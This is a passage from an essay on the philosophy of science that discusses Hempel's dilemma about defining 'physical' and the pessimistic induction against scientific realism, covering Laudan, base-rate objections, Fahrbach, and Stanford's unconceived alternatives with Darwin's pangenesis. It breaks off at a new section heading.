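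Van Fraassen concludes that materialism is a cluster of attitudes, chiefly strong deference to science about what exists and a readiness to believe that present science is more or less complete. He offers this as a diagnosis, not a refutation. If he is right, the pessimistic induction cannot show that materialism is false, because attitudes are neither true nor false. But materialists would lose a great deal, since they could no longer claim that materialism is true.

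There are good reasons to doubt the diagnosis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Democritus was a materialist although there was no science of physics for him to defer to. And if physicists in the year 3000 found that they needed something like Descartes's souls, a person who deferred to them would hardly be a materialist. Van Fraassen also passes over the fact that materialists accepted gravity, fields and quantum chance, but not every force that scientists proposed. Ludwig Büchner, a well-known German materialist, argued against vital force in 1855, when Liebig still defended it. Materialists seem to have been willing to give up almost any belief about matter as long as the basic ingredients of the world included nothing like a mind or a purpose.

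### Hempel's dilemma

In 1980 the philosopher Carl Hempel asked which physics is meant when people claim that the language of physics is enough for all of science. It could hardly be that of the eighteenth century, with its caloric, or that of today, which will change too. Crane and Mellor made this into an objection to materialism in general. Daniel Stoljar, in *Hempel's Dilemma*, sets it out roughly as follows:

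1. If "physical" means whatever present physics describes, materialism is false.
2. If "physical" means whatever an ideal, finished physics would describe, we do not know what materialism claims.
3. It has to mean one or the other.
4. Therefore either materialism is false or we do not know what it claims.

The pessimistic induction supports the first premise. Melnyk, who does not accept the dilemma, stated the reasoning in 1997: past theories in physics have usually proved false and incomplete by today's standards, so today's very probably are too. Incompleteness is the more serious problem for materialists. On this definition, their view is false if the world contains anything that present physics omits and that does not depend on what present physics includes. The physics of 1900 omitted the forces that hold atomic nuclei together, and those forces do not depend on anything it included.

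Physicists have misjudged how close their field was to completion before. Firt, Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in a paper called *Hempel's Dilemma*, quote Albert Michelson, who wrote in 1903 that the more important fundamental laws had all been discovered. In 1980 Stephen Hawking thought a complete theory might arrive by the end of the century. By 2002 he believed the search would never end, and he was glad.

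Unsolved problems in current physics also support the first premise. Physicists have not combined general relativity with quantum theory, and most think that dark matter consists of some particle not yet on their list of known particles. If it does, materialism as defined by today's list is already false. Nobody would regard this as evidence for dualism, which suggests that the list is a poor way to define materialism.

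Another problem with the second premise is that a finished physics might include mental properties among its basic ones. Everything would then be "physical", and materialism would be true even though the dualists had been right.

Stoljar himself rejects the third premise. Medieval physicists thought that a thrown stone keeps moving because the thrower has given it a power called impetus. Impetus does not exist, so neither present physics nor a finished physics would include it, yet it is clearly meant to be a physical property. "Physical" must therefore mean something like "described by a theory of the physical kind", rather than "described by this or that particular theory". This is convincing up to a point, but Stoljar admits that it is very hard to say what kind that is.

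### Four ways to say what "physical" means

Melnyk accepts the definition by present physics and denies that it makes materialism unreasonable. He argues that present physics is more likely to be true than any rival anyone has formulated, and that a future theory nobody has thought of does not count as a rival. But a theory can be more likely than every known rival and still probably be false, just as the favourite in a large field of horses usually loses. Smart gave a more limited version of this reply. He argued that brains are made of ordinary matter, which physicists understand very well, so revolutions elsewhere in physics should not affect our account of the mind. He may be right, but his argument protects only materialism about the mind, and someone who fully accepts the pessimistic induction would not exempt ordinary matter either.

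Vicente agrees that the detailed theories will probably change, so he defines the physical by a small core that has survived earlier changes. This core consists of energy, momentum, electric charge and a few other conserved quantities, the bodies that have them, and the forces that transfer them. He considers listing the four known forces but decides against it, because the discovery of a fifth would not worry any materialist. He also likes that the definition uses the same physics that supports the completeness of physics, so materialists claim no more than their main argument can establish.

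This definition is much safer than Melnyk's, but even conservation of energy may have exceptions. When the expansion of the universe doubles the wavelength of light from a distant galaxy, the light loses half its energy, and physicists disagree about whether that energy goes anywhere. Vicente deals with such cases by requiring conservation only where space-time itself cannot store energy. A bigger difficulty is that a mental force could also conserve energy, as some dualists have proposed. Vicente replies that such a force is very unlikely to be found, because the known forces already explain how bodies move. He may well be right, but then the evidence, not his definition, excludes the mental force.

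Montero and Papineau take "physical" to mean "non-mental" when the argument is about the mind. In 2006, Jessica Wilson proposed a more careful version, in which the physical is what fundamental physics deals with, provided that it is not fundamentally mental. This "no fundamental mentality" condition allows pain to be physical if it consists of something non-mental, and it fits what materialists have refused to give up. The main objection concerns things that are neither mental nor, intuitively, physical. A vital force would satisfy Montero and Papineau's definition, and it would satisfy Wilson's too if physicists ever adopted such a force. Vicente adds the example of astrological influences, which he notes the astronomer Carl Sagan rejected because no known force could carry them. Defining the physical as non-mental is therefore good enough for the dispute about minds, but not for the claim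 that everything is physical.

The last proposal is structural. Theories in physics change, but perhaps all of them describe the world in terms of mathematics, causes and laws. If so, we can define the physical as whatever can be described in those terms, and leave the details to future physicists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Stoljar's objection that physicists also tell us about mass, charge and electrons, and that a purely structural vocabulary may not be able to express all this. The fewer terms we allow, the closer we come to Newman's problem, in which we learn little more from a claim about pure structure than how many things there are.

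### What later physicists can still tell apart

In *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, Gyenis (2025) asks which situations physicists can tell apart by observation, and whether they lose any of these distinctions when their theories change. He asks these questions instead of trying to define the physical.

Suppose we have three identical sealed boxes of air, two at 20 °C and one at 60 °C. A physicist of 1816 would put the first two in one group and the hot one in another, and would say that the hot box contains more caloric. A physicist today who could follow the molecules would put each box in a group of its own, because the molecules move differently in all three. Caloric has disappeared from the theory, but the hot box is still separate from the other two. The new sorting divides the old groups further and never merges them.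 (Gyenis himself compares two boxes, using the theories of heat that physicists accept today.)

His general definition works in the same way. Take any region of space over some period, such as a room for five minutes. Some of the descriptions that a theory allows will match what we can observe there, within the accuracy the theory is meant to have. Gyenis calls the set of all these descriptions the region's empirical content. An old theory depends on a new one, in his sense, if for every pair of regions:

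old content of region 1 ≠ old content of region 2 → new content of region 1 ≠ new content of region 2

Newton's theory of gravity depends on general relativity in the sense that, over ten years, astronomers can use general relativity to distinguish any two planetary systems that they can distinguish with Newton's theory. The reverse is not true. Over a million years, Newton's error of 43 arcseconds a century for Mercury adds up to about 119 degrees, so none of his descriptions of the solar system fits, while general relativity still works.

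Gyenis then argues as follows:

1. Whenever psychologists can find a difference between two situations, physicists can find one too.
2. Up to now, later physics has kept every observable distinction that earlier physics could draw.
3. Future physics will therefore probably keep those that present physics can draw.
4. So whenever today's psychologists can find a difference, future physicists will find one as well, whatever they then believe matter to be.

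He supports the first step with the example of two women who have never seen red, each in a sealed room. After a beep, a loudspeaker asks each whether her knowledge of red has changed. If one answers yes and the other no, a physicist can detect the difference between the sound waves in the two rooms. The same goes for any other test a psychologist might use, because every result must appear as something like speech, movement or an instrument reading.

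The third step is what Gyenis calls an optimistic induction, based on the distinctions that physicists have kept. It does not contradict the pessimistic induction, which is based on the entities they have given up. Gyenis adds that physicists would be very reluctant to abandon a theory if doing so left them unable to detect a difference they could detect before.

Historians have described cases in which a new theory lost some of the successes of the old one. Gyenis replies that in the cases he knows of, scientists lost explanations but not the ability to distinguish things. Phlogiston fits his reply well, since chemists who gave it up could no longer explain why metals are alike but could still tell a metal from a calx. N-rays, a new radiation that René Blondlot thought he could detect in 1903, are a more awkward case. A visiting physicist showed that the effect disappeared under proper controls,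 and physicists stopped distinguishing N-rays from other radiation. Gyenis does not count this as a loss, because the distinction was never real.

That is fair for N-rays, but counting every lost distinction as unreal risks making the rule true by definition. Gyenis guards against this by pointing out that controls against wishful thinking do not depend on any particular theory of matter. He supports the historical premise with examples but does not claim to have proved it. Even so, the premise is more plausible than a claim that physicists will keep believing in the same things.

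Gyenis's conclusion is weaker than materialism. He admits that two situations might differ mentally without any observable difference, but thinks we should have little confidence in a difference that we can't detect with any theory. His argument also doesn't count against many property dualists. They think that laws of nature tie each experience to a brain state, so that every mental difference comes with a physical one, and they can therefore accept all four steps. Gyenis has defended the claim that observable mental differences depend on physical ones, which can hold even if physicists completely change their view of what exists.

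### Does the dilemma affect dualists too?

Firt and colleagues argue that Hempel's dilemma applies to any theory that explains what we observe by a deeper structure and is open to revision, so it is no reason to prefer dualism. Dualists need an account of matter, an account of the mind and usually principles connecting the two. Present versions of all three are probably false or incomplete, and nobody knows what will replace them. On this view, the dilemma is a general doubt about deep explanations and gives materialists no special reason to worry.

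Buzaglo answers that this depends on why we expect present theories to fail. If the reason is the pessimistic induction, the doubt covers only the unobservable things that scientists postulate to explain what we observe. Scientists stopped believing in caloric, for example, without doubting that there was hot water. Buzaglo argues that pain is more like hot water, because it is something we want to explain, not something invented as an explanation. A dualist who says only that pains are not physical, and offers no theory of souls, can therefore accept the induction in full. Firt and colleagues object that even reports of our own experience depend on theory. Buzaglo replies that reports about pendulums also depend on theory, and pendulums are still observable.

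The other reason to expect failure is that physics is unsettled, including in its conflicting interpretations of quantum theory. Firt and colleagues mention proposals in which a conscious observer plays a part in quantum measurement. Gyenis answers that other versions of the theory, such as Bohm's, make the same predictions without mentioning minds. Buzaglo points out that if physicists did one day include mental properties among the basic ones, this would refute materialism but be acceptable to dualists, who never wanted to exclude the mental. Our everyday understanding of beliefs and pains has also changed much less over the centuries than physics has.

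He concedes that the pessimistic induction does threaten dualists who propose souls or special quantum processes in the brain, although a physics that included the mental would not threaten them either. Dualists who escape the induction do so by explaining very little. Even they have to say that pain is not physical, and if nobody knows what "physical" means, that denial is as unclear as the materialist's claim. The dualist's obvious solution is to say that pain does not depend on anything non-mental. Stoljar makes a similar point about a well-known argument against materialism, which, if it worked, would show that no other facts of any kind settle the facts about experience. But if dualists may state their view this way, materialists may reply that pain depends wholly on non-mental things. Both sides then have a definite claim about the mind, without having to guess what physicists will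 discover next.

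## The general argument that successful theories turn out false

The overturned theories described so far differ in how well they predicted and in how much of them later scientists kept. The last column of the table shows whether anyone had thought of the replacement, at least in outline, while the older theory was still standard.

| Theory | Novel predictions | What overturned it | What survived | Successor already known? |
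|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy's astronomy | Probably the changing brightness of Mars | The phases of Venus, then Newton's physics | The planets' periods and the ratios between distances | Partly. Aristarchus had proposed a moving Earth, but not ellipses |
| Crystal spheres | None | The comets and Brahe's crossing paths | Almost nothing | Partly. Many scholars thought the heavens were fluid |
| Mercury and Sulphur in metals | None | Failure to make gold, then Lavoisier's elements | The idea that metals share ingredients, in a new form | No |
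| Phlogiston | Hydrogen turns a calx into metal | Weighing gases, and the composition of water | The grouping of burning with the making of a calx | No |
| Caloric | Arguably the speed of sound, from unrelated measurements | Joule's experiments | Laplace's formula and Carnot's result about engines | Yes, the idea that heat is motion |
| Ether | The bright spot in a disc's shadow | Michelson and Morley's result, then relativity | Fresnel's equations | No |
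| Vital force | None | Calorimetry, biochemistry and research on nerves | Very little | Yes, in outline |
| Newton's gravity | Neptune | The orbit of Mercury, then general relativity | The law of attraction, as a close approximation | No |

Four of the eight theories made fairly clear novel predictions: Ptolemy's astronomy, phlogiston, the ether and Newton's gravity. Later scientists kept something useful from each of these, whereas hardly anything remains of the spheres or vital force, which predicted nothing new. A realist would hope for this pattern, but eight famous cases are too few to establish a rule, and the pessimist's argument is about science as a whole.

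### Putnam, Hesse and Laudan

Hilary Putnam, whose remark gave the no-miracles argument its name, also stated a blunt argument against realism, though he did not accept it. A theoretical word refers if it picks out something that exists. In 1978 Putnam imagined someone reasoning that no theoretical word scientists used more than fifty years ago referred to anything, so none of today's words will turn out to refer either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought realists would face this disaster if words did not keep their reference when theories change.

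Taken literally, the premise is false, because chemists wrote about atoms long before 1928 and atoms exist. A weaker premise requires deciding what to count. *Pessimistic Inductions*, a set of seminar slides on a 2015 paper by the philosopher Brad Wray, describes a choice between a large sample and a sensible one. Counting every theoretical term in every science gives a large sample, but the cases have little in common.

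Mary Hesse's version, from 1976, does not depend on counting:

1. Every basic theory is an answer to the question of what the world is made of.
2. The answers that scientists have given contradict one another, so they cannot all be true.
3. Our own answer deserves no special treatment.
4. Therefore all the answers are false.

The conclusion is slightly too strong. If twenty theories contradict one another, at most one of them is true, but one may be. If we had no reason to prefer ours, it would have at most a one in twenty chance of being true, which is still too low to justify believing it. So the argument depends almost entirely on the third step.

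Larry Laudan's argument is the one most philosophers discuss. Vecsey (2024), in *Must Scientific Realists Respond to the Challenge of the PMI?*, traces it to Laudan's 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems*, where Laudan argues that most fundamental theories of the past turned out to be false, so presumably the current ones will too. Laudan did not think this made science worthless. He measured progress by how many problems a theory solves, which we can judge without knowing whether the theory is true.

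His 1981 article gives twelve examples. Seven are already familiar: the crystal spheres, phlogiston, caloric, the vibratory theory of heat, vital force, and separate ethers for light and for electromagnetism. The other five are:

- the theory that health depends on a balance of four fluids, or humours
- the theory that electrified bodies attract things by giving off thin streams of matter, called effluvia
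- the theory that sudden catastrophes, including Noah's flood, shaped the Earth's surface
- the theory that a body left to itself keeps moving in a circle
- the theory that living things can arise from non-living matter

Laudan added that for every highly successful theory whose central terms refer to real things, one could probably find half a dozen successful ones whose terms do not. This famous six-to-one ratio is a guess, which Laudan introduced with "I daresay" and did not base on a count. Counting would be hard because there is no agreed way to tell where one theory ends and the next begins. Newton's mechanics, for example, changed so much over two centuries that it could count as one theory or as a dozen.

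Several of the twelve are also weak examples if success requires novel predictions, since Laudan counted explanations as successes too. Later philosophers have looked for stronger examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints two lists of theories chosen for their impressive predictions, one of 13 by Timothy Lyons and one of 20 by Peter Vickers.

One of Vickers's cases is the Titius–Bode law, an eighteenth-century rule for the planets' distances from the Sun. It adds 4 to each of the numbers 0, 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on, then divides by 10. With the Earth's distance from the Sun as the unit, the results are close to the distances of the six planets then known, except that nothing was known at 2.8. The next number after Saturn's is 19.6, and in 1781 William Herschel found Uranus at 19.2. In 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found the small body Ceres at 2.8. The rule then put the next planet at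 38.8, but Neptune is at 30.1. Nobody has found a law of nature behind the rule, so its two good predictions may have been luck. But the longer lists also include Newton's mechanics and Mendeleev's periodic law, which most realists would call approximately true, so the length of these lists is little evidence of how often success misleads.

### What the counterexamples prove

Philosophers still disagree about what kind of argument Laudan was making. Vecsey notes that James Ladyman reads it as an induction, while Lyons reads it as a deduction from counterexamples. These two versions of the argument have different conclusions and weaknesses.

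Laudan's list of successful but false theories is poor evidence for the inductive conclusion that most of today's successful theories are probably false. He chose the theories because they were successful and false, so we cannot infer from them how common such theories are. The induction also ignores the evidence for any particular theory, so it applies equally to the germ theory of disease and the theory of humours.

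Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, prefers to read Laudan as reducing a realist assumption to absurdity:

1. Suppose that success is a reliable sign of truth.
2. Then most of today's successful theories are true.
3. Many past theories contradict today's, so those past theories were false.
4. Many of them were successful all the same.
5. Therefore success is not a reliable sign of truth.

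This argument makes no prediction. As Saatsi points out, its conclusion could hold even if every theory we now accept were true. It removes the realist's reason for believing those theories and leaves us with no opinion on whether they are true. It also avoids an awkward feature of the inductive reading, in which the pessimist relies on modern physics to establish that caloric does not exist and then concludes that modern physics is probably false. In Saatsi's version, the pessimist assumes that modern physics can be trusted, as the realist does, only for the sake of argument.

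If realists claim that every successful theory is approximately true, one counterexample is enough to refute them, and it need not come from history. Moti Mizrahi thinks that realists should claim only that successful theories are typically approximately true, just as birds typically fly even though kiwis don't. Worrall, though a realist himself, rejects this defence in *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*. He thinks that if even a minority of theories with striking predictions turned out to be radically false, it would no longer make sense to call such success by a false theory a miracle.

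Mizrahi's position is easier to defend, since Drude's cancelling errors show that false assumptions can produce very accurate results. But a realist who allows exceptions is making a claim about frequencies, and has to say something about how often theories are true in the first place.

Laudan had another objection that does not depend on the list. Realists say we should believe realism because it explains the success of science. This will not persuade their opponents, who doubt that explaining something well is a sign of truth. Laudan added that realists would not accept a scientific theory on such evidence. They would want it to predict something new, and realism was devised to explain a success everyone already knew about. He claimed only to have shown that nobody had yet made a good case for realism, not to have refuted it in principle.

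### How theories of reference change the count

Whether a past theory counts as a failure depends partly on what it takes for a word to refer to something. On the older, descriptive view, a word refers to whatever fits its users' description. John Dalton described atoms as indivisible, but nothing in chemistry is indivisible. On a strict version of this view, Dalton's "atom" therefore referred to nothing, and the pessimist can count his theory as a failure.

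In the 1970s the philosopher Saul Kripke, followed by Putnam, proposed that what a word refers to depends on causes instead. Someone introduces the word "electricity" for whatever produces certain sparks and shocks. Later scientists who use the word are talking about the same thing, even if they describe it differently. The history of electricity then looks like a series of improving accounts of one thing, which is what realists want.

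This makes it too easy for a word to refer. If "phlogiston" means whatever is responsible for burning, then it refers to oxygen, and Priestley was talking about oxygen when he spoke of "dephlogisticated air". Any word introduced to explain a real effect will refer to something, as long as the effect has a cause. Most philosophers who discuss the problem now think a word refers to a thing only if the thing causes the effects and also fits the main part of the description.

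Putnam and Psillos disagree about how much of the description attached to a term has to fit for the term to refer. Putnam counted Dalton's "atom" and Niels Bohr's "electron" as referring, but not "ether". Psillos does count "ether". Laudan's ratio can therefore change with the standard for reference, even when the historical facts stay the same.

David Papineau has suggested avoiding the problem by asking whether anything exists that behaves nearly as the theory says, whatever we call it. He admits that this does not answer the pessimist, because many past theories may fail this test too.

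Reference would not give realists all they need anyway. Laudan observes that theories about real things are often unsuccessful. Nineteenth-century chemists repeatedly found evidence against William Prout's idea that heavier atoms are made from hydrogen, although atomic nuclei do contain hydrogen nuclei. Alfred Wegener's theory of drifting continents was unsuccessful for about thirty years. Geologists who believed that the continents stay in place had a successful science between about 1920 and 1960. They were talking about real continents, but one of their most basic beliefs about them was wrong. Selective realists ask which of a theory's claims were right, which is more useful than asking which of its words referred.

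### The base rate of true theories

Even an accurate count of successful false theories would not show that success is an unreliable sign of truth. Peter Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, explains this using the base rate, here the share of true theories among all those that scientists propose.

Suppose that scientists have proposed 1,000 theories and only 20 are true. All 20 succeed. Success is also a strict test, since only 5% of false theories pass it. But 5% of the 980 false theories is 49, so 69 theories succeed and 49 of them are false. Now suppose instead that half of the 1,000 theories are true, and keep the test the same:

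| True theories | False theories | True and successful | False and successful | Share of successful theories that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 980 | 20 | 49 | 71% |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 25 | 5% |

The test is equally good in both rows. In the first row, most successful theories are false only because true theories are rare. A realist can therefore accept everything on Laudan's list and conclude that scientists used to propose very few true theories. Even the ratio of six to one is compatible with this test if about 8 theories in 1,000 were true.

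Colin Howson pointed out in 2000 that the same arithmetic is a problem for realists, who argue that a successful theory is probably true because false theories would hardly ever succeed. The first row shows that this does not follow. *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Magnus and Callender, 2004) applies the point to both sides and compares success to a medical test. If one person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test is positive for everyone who has it and for 5% of those who do not, about 51 people in 1,000 will test positive, but only one of them will have the disease.

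Doctors can deal with this by giving the 51 a more expensive test or waiting to see who develops symptoms. Magnus and Callender argue that philosophers have no such option, because all we ever see from a true theory is more success, which doesn't settle whether it is true. They conclude that the no-miracles argument is unnecessary if we already know that many of our theories are true, and circular if we don't, because it assumes that they are.

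Stricter tests would help the realist. If only one false theory in 1,000 made a striking novel prediction, the 980 false theories would produce about one such success, and 20 of the 21 successful theories would be true. This is a good reason to insist on novel predictions. But nobody has measured how often false theories make them, and cases like the Titius–Bode law suggest it is not very rare.

Saatsi objects that Lewis's measure depends on theories nobody cares about. To say what percentage of false theories succeed, we have to decide which false theories to count, and there are many bad ideas we could include. Suppose we add 9,000 hopeless theories to the first row of the table. The share of false theories that succeed drops from 5% to about 0.5%, so success now looks like a very good test of truth, yet 71% of the successful theories are still false. Saatsi is right that this kind of reliability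 is easy to get, and it is not what realists meant when they said that success is a sign of truth.

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed in 2018 that realists should start from how often theories in a field succeed. Suppose 400 theories out of 1,000 succeed, and at most 5% of false theories do. Then no more than 50 of the 400 can be false, so at least 350 are true, and the base rate of true theories cannot be tiny. This is correct, and it means that realists need not guess the base rate. But they need to count the theories that failed as well as those that succeeded, and they need the 5% figure, which Laudan's examples call into question.

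Florian Boge raised a different objection, asking why we should judge a new theory by the record of older theories on the same subject. If a few weather forecasters in ancient Greece had done fairly well, we would not expect the same of a new one just because she also talked about the weather. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, defends Dawid and Hartmann's approach, in which people who begin with different expectations can keep testing theories and their estimates will gradually converge. That may take a long time in a field that produces only a few major theories a century.

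Other realists say they never meant to argue from percentages. *The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) limits the claim to well-established theories, a small group in which true ones may be common. Worrall limits it to individual theories with striking predictions, and supports it with an example from Poincaré. Brahe's observations of the planets all lay on Kepler's ellipses, and Kepler never considered that Brahe might have happened to look only when a planet was crossing its ellipse. Everyone, including philosophers who do not believe in electrons, refuses to believe in coincidences like that.

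Worrall's example shows why the no-miracles argument is so persuasive, but it does not solve the base-rate problem. We reject coincidence as an explanation in Kepler's case partly because we already think planets follow fairly simple paths. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, thinks a purely probabilistic version of the argument is unlikely to work, and considers whether realists should instead present it as an inference to the best explanation. Laudan's objection that realists' opponents reject such inferences would then apply again.

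### Lange's turnover fallacy

In 2002, Marc Lange described another way to misread the record. Suppose that nine of ten scientific fields have kept their first theory, while the tenth has replaced its theory 20 times and is now using its twenty-first. Scientists have accepted 30 theories and given up 20, so two-thirds of all theories have failed. Yet at every moment, nine of the ten theories in use were ones that lasted. Someone who expected two-thirds of present theories to fail would be badly wrong.

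To avoid the mistake, the pessimist must instead show that at most times in the past, most of the theories scientists accepted were false. This is much harder than listing failures, because it requires a full survey of what scientists believed in a given year, including the unremarkable theories that were correct. A survey for 1780 would include phlogiston and caloric, but also the circulation of the blood and the motion of the Earth.

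Saatsi replies that the mistake affects only predictions about which theories scientists will replace, and that Laudan doesn't rely on such predictions when he argues against the link between success and truth. He adds that the nine stable theories might also be false. Realists appeal to a theory's success, not its age, and Saatsi knows of no argument that success and age together are a sign of truth. Age alone is not a sign of truth, since Ptolemy's system lasted about 1,400 years.

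But Lange's point does count against Putnam's version and against anyone who infers that a particular theory will turn out false because scientists have often been wrong. A pessimist can partly avoid it by arguing about one field at a time, as Samuel Ruhmkorff does for medicine in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*.

### Mizrahi's random sample

If Laudan's list is a biased sample, the obvious remedy is to draw a better one. Mizrahi (2013) collected 124 examples of things called theories from various sources and picked 40 at random. He sorted them into three groups:

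- 72% were accepted
- 15% were abandoned
- 12% were still under debate

He argued that this sample supports an optimistic induction better than a pessimistic one. In 2016 he reported further random samples of theories and of the things they postulate, and again did not find significantly more abandoned ones than accepted ones.

Random sampling is better than choosing cases by hand, but it does not answer the pessimist. A sample of 40 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, though even at the low end of that range most of the theories would be accepted ones. A larger problem is where the theories came from. People write less about abandoned theories than about current ones, and many abandoned theories have been forgotten. Some of the accepted theories may also be recent and have had little time to fail.

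The main weakness is that "accepted" means that scientists now consider a theory true, which the pessimist does not deny. A similar sample in 1780 would have included phlogiston theory among the accepted theories. Mizrahi has shown that most of the theories we now remember have not been abandoned, but counting the theories accepted today cannot show how long they will remain accepted.

### Fahrbach and the growth of science

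Ludwig Fahrbach gives a different reason why Laudan's sample is misleading: it comes from a time when there was very little science. The numbers of scientists and papers have doubled every 15 to 20 years for about three centuries. In the 1960s, Derek de Solla Price had already found such growth. Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *The Scientization of Science 1900–2020*, credit him with showing that publications had doubled every 10 to 15 years for at least a century, though his forecast that the growth would level off proved wrong.

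If the amount of scientific work doubles every 20 years, seven-eighths of all scientific work was done in the last 60 years. Fahrbach (2009), *How the Growth of Science Ended Theory Change*, estimates that at least 80% has been done since 1950. All the theories on Laudan's list were abandoned more than a century ago, during the first 5% of scientific work. Fahrbach claims that the best theories have hardly changed since 1950, and challenges pessimists to find even one or two convincing exceptions. His examples of successful theories, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, include the atomic theory of matter, evolution, and the role of bacteria and viruses in infectious disease.

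He also points out that success comes in degrees. A theory that has passed a thousand demanding tests is more successful than one that has passed ten, so failures among modestly successful theories are weak evidence about the most successful ones. This is the best part of his argument because it gives a reason the amount of work should matter.

The main doubt is whether more papers mean more tests. Publishing is easier now than in the seventeenth century, and thousands of papers may apply a theory without testing it. Florian Müller adds that returns diminish, since basic results usually take less effort than progress in an advanced field. Ten times as many papers may therefore bring much less than ten times as much success.

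Laudan's example of geology may also be one of the exceptions that Fahrbach asks for, since most geologists believed in fixed continents until the 1960s. Fahrbach could fairly answer that this belief always had far less support than atoms have. But if every abandoned theory is excluded as not successful enough, the claim that the best theories last becomes true by definition. Laudan made the same objection about mature science.

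### Could someone have said the same in 1890?

In *The pessimistic induction and the exponential growth of science reassessed*, Wray objects to Fahrbach that earlier scientists could have used the same argument. They could have pointed to the growth of science in their own time and concluded that their theories would last. In 1950 they could have dismissed everything before 1890 as unrepresentative, and in 1890 everything before 1830. We know they would have been mistaken, so we should not trust the argument when we make it ourselves.

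Wray is right that growth alone cannot make the present special. If scientific work doubles steadily every 20 years, seven-eighths of all the work done up to any date was done in the 60 years before it. He concludes that realists have to find a difference that matters between past and present theories. In *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science* (2018), he describes the appeal to growth as a tacit claim of privilege for present theories, the kind of claim that Hesse's principle rules out.

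But the earlier scientists could not have made quite the same argument, because Fahrbach relies on stability as well as growth. A physicist who looked back 60 years in 1890 would have seen the caloric theory collapse, and one who did so in 1950 would have seen relativity and quantum theory arrive. The physicist of 1890 could still have pointed to the ether and Newton's gravity, which had both lasted the whole 60 years and been very successful. So our position differs from theirs, but by less than Fahrbach needs.

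Psillos, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that Wray's argument depends on an unstated assumption that science is equally far from the truth at every date. If theories have been getting closer to the truth, later ones are less likely to be overturned, and the failures of earlier ones are a poor guide to how they will fare. Wray's assumption would imply that general relativity is as likely to be overturned by 2100 as Aristotle's celestial spheres once were, although the evidence for general relativity is far better.

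He is right that we cannot assume equal chances. But Aristotle's spheres are too easy a comparison, and Newton's theory of gravity in 1850 is a better one. It had excellent evidence and had just predicted Neptune, yet Einstein still replaced it. That evidence did ensure that the theory stayed accurate for nearly everything astronomers had measured. Good evidence seems to make it unlikely that a theory will be discarded entirely, as the spheres were, but it gives much less assurance that the theory's account of what exists will last.

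Some realists try to distinguish current theories from overturned ones by the quality of their evidence. Gerald Doppelt argues that the best current theories meet standards of success that earlier ones could not have reached. A pessimist will answer that the best theories of 1850 also met higher standards than those of 1650, and that standards will rise again. Doppelt replies that standards change more slowly than theories do. Even if he is right, Alai objects, he still has to explain why older theories made successful novel predictions, and the natural explanation is that parts of them were true.

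Psillos thinks we should stop asking how likely an average theory is to be true. The evidence for atoms includes Perrin's thirteen ways of counting molecules, and the failure of the theory of humours does not weaken it. Magnus and Callender reach a similar view after giving up on both general arguments. They recommend arguing about atoms or neutrinos one at a time, using the evidence that scientists use. Psillos still counts history as a second kind of evidence, about how reliable scientific methods are. A physicist who has strong evidence for a particle should believe in it more readily than the pessimist allows, but should also take into account that Maxwell had strong evidence for the ether.

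## Whether anyone can tell which theories will last

Maxwell believed in the ether partly because he could not imagine an alternative. Kyle Stanford thinks scientists regularly make this kind of mistake, and he based a new argument against realism on it in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*.

### Stanford's unconceived alternatives

Scientists often choose a theory by listing the possible explanations and eliminating all but one. This works only if the true explanation is on the list. Stanford calls a rival missing from the list an unconceived alternative, and *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* sets two conditions for one. The evidence available at the time must have supported it well, and it must have been serious enough for scientists to accept it later. The second condition excludes the far-fetched possibilities that philosophers can always invent.

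His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists rely on elimination for many of their theories about things far beyond our senses.
2. They have repeatedly failed to think of a rival that fitted the evidence equally well and that later scientists adopted.
3. Today's scientists are no better at imagining every possibility.
4. So theories that rest on elimination today probably have good rivals that nobody has thought of.

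A realist can answer Laudan by pointing out that present theories are more successful than past ones. This answer works less well against Stanford, because his third step is about scientists, and it is harder to argue that they have become more imaginative.

### Darwin, Galton and Weismann on heredity

Stanford's main example begins with pangenesis, a theory Charles Darwin proposed in 1868. Darwin supposed that every cell throws off tiny particles called gemmules, which circulate through the body, multiply by dividing and collect in the reproductive cells. In the offspring, they direct the growth of parts like those they came from. The theory explained why children resemble their parents, why a salamander can regrow a leg (gemmules gather at the wound) and why a grandparent's features sometimes reappear (gemmules can lie dormant for generations).

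In Darwin's theory of pangenesis, the parent's nose helps to cause the child's nose. In modern genetics, neither nose causes the other, and both result from hereditary material that parent and child share. This second kind of theory fits the facts Darwin wanted to explain at least as well, but he never seriously considered it. He called pangenesis "provisional" in print, but he was much more confident in a letter of 1868, where he wrote that if the theory was stillborn it would some day reappear under another name.

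Darwin's cousin Francis Galton looked for gemmules by transfusing blood between rabbits of different breeds, and found no effect on their young. By 1875 he held that a fertilised egg contains a stock of hereditary elements. A few develop into the body, while most of the rest stay latent and can pass to the next generation. Darwin did not see the point even when Galton explained it to him, but Galton also missed flaws in his own theory. In *A Theory of Heredity*, he told readers they could "rest assured" that the science of heredity must be founded on separate organic units, each partly independent of the others. He assumed that each hereditary element turns into a part of the body and has the same effect whatever surrounds it. Geneticists later rejected both assumptions.

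August Weismann's mistaken belief that different cells must receive different hereditary material fits the same pattern. He called this material the germ plasm, which Zou's *The Germ-Plasm* describes as a substance in the germ cells that carries hereditary information. In many animals the first two cells of the embryo already give rise to quite different parts of the body, so Weismann, whom Stanford quotes, thought it "inevitable" that their hereditary material differs.

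These are good examples of able scientists who mistook the limits of their imagination for limits on what could be true. They are slightly weaker as examples of scientists who missed a rival theory that the evidence already supported. Darwin missed a general kind of theory, but the evidence of 1868 gave no particular support to genes on chromosomes, so nobody could reasonably have accepted modern genetics then.

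### Did biologists believe in pangenesis?

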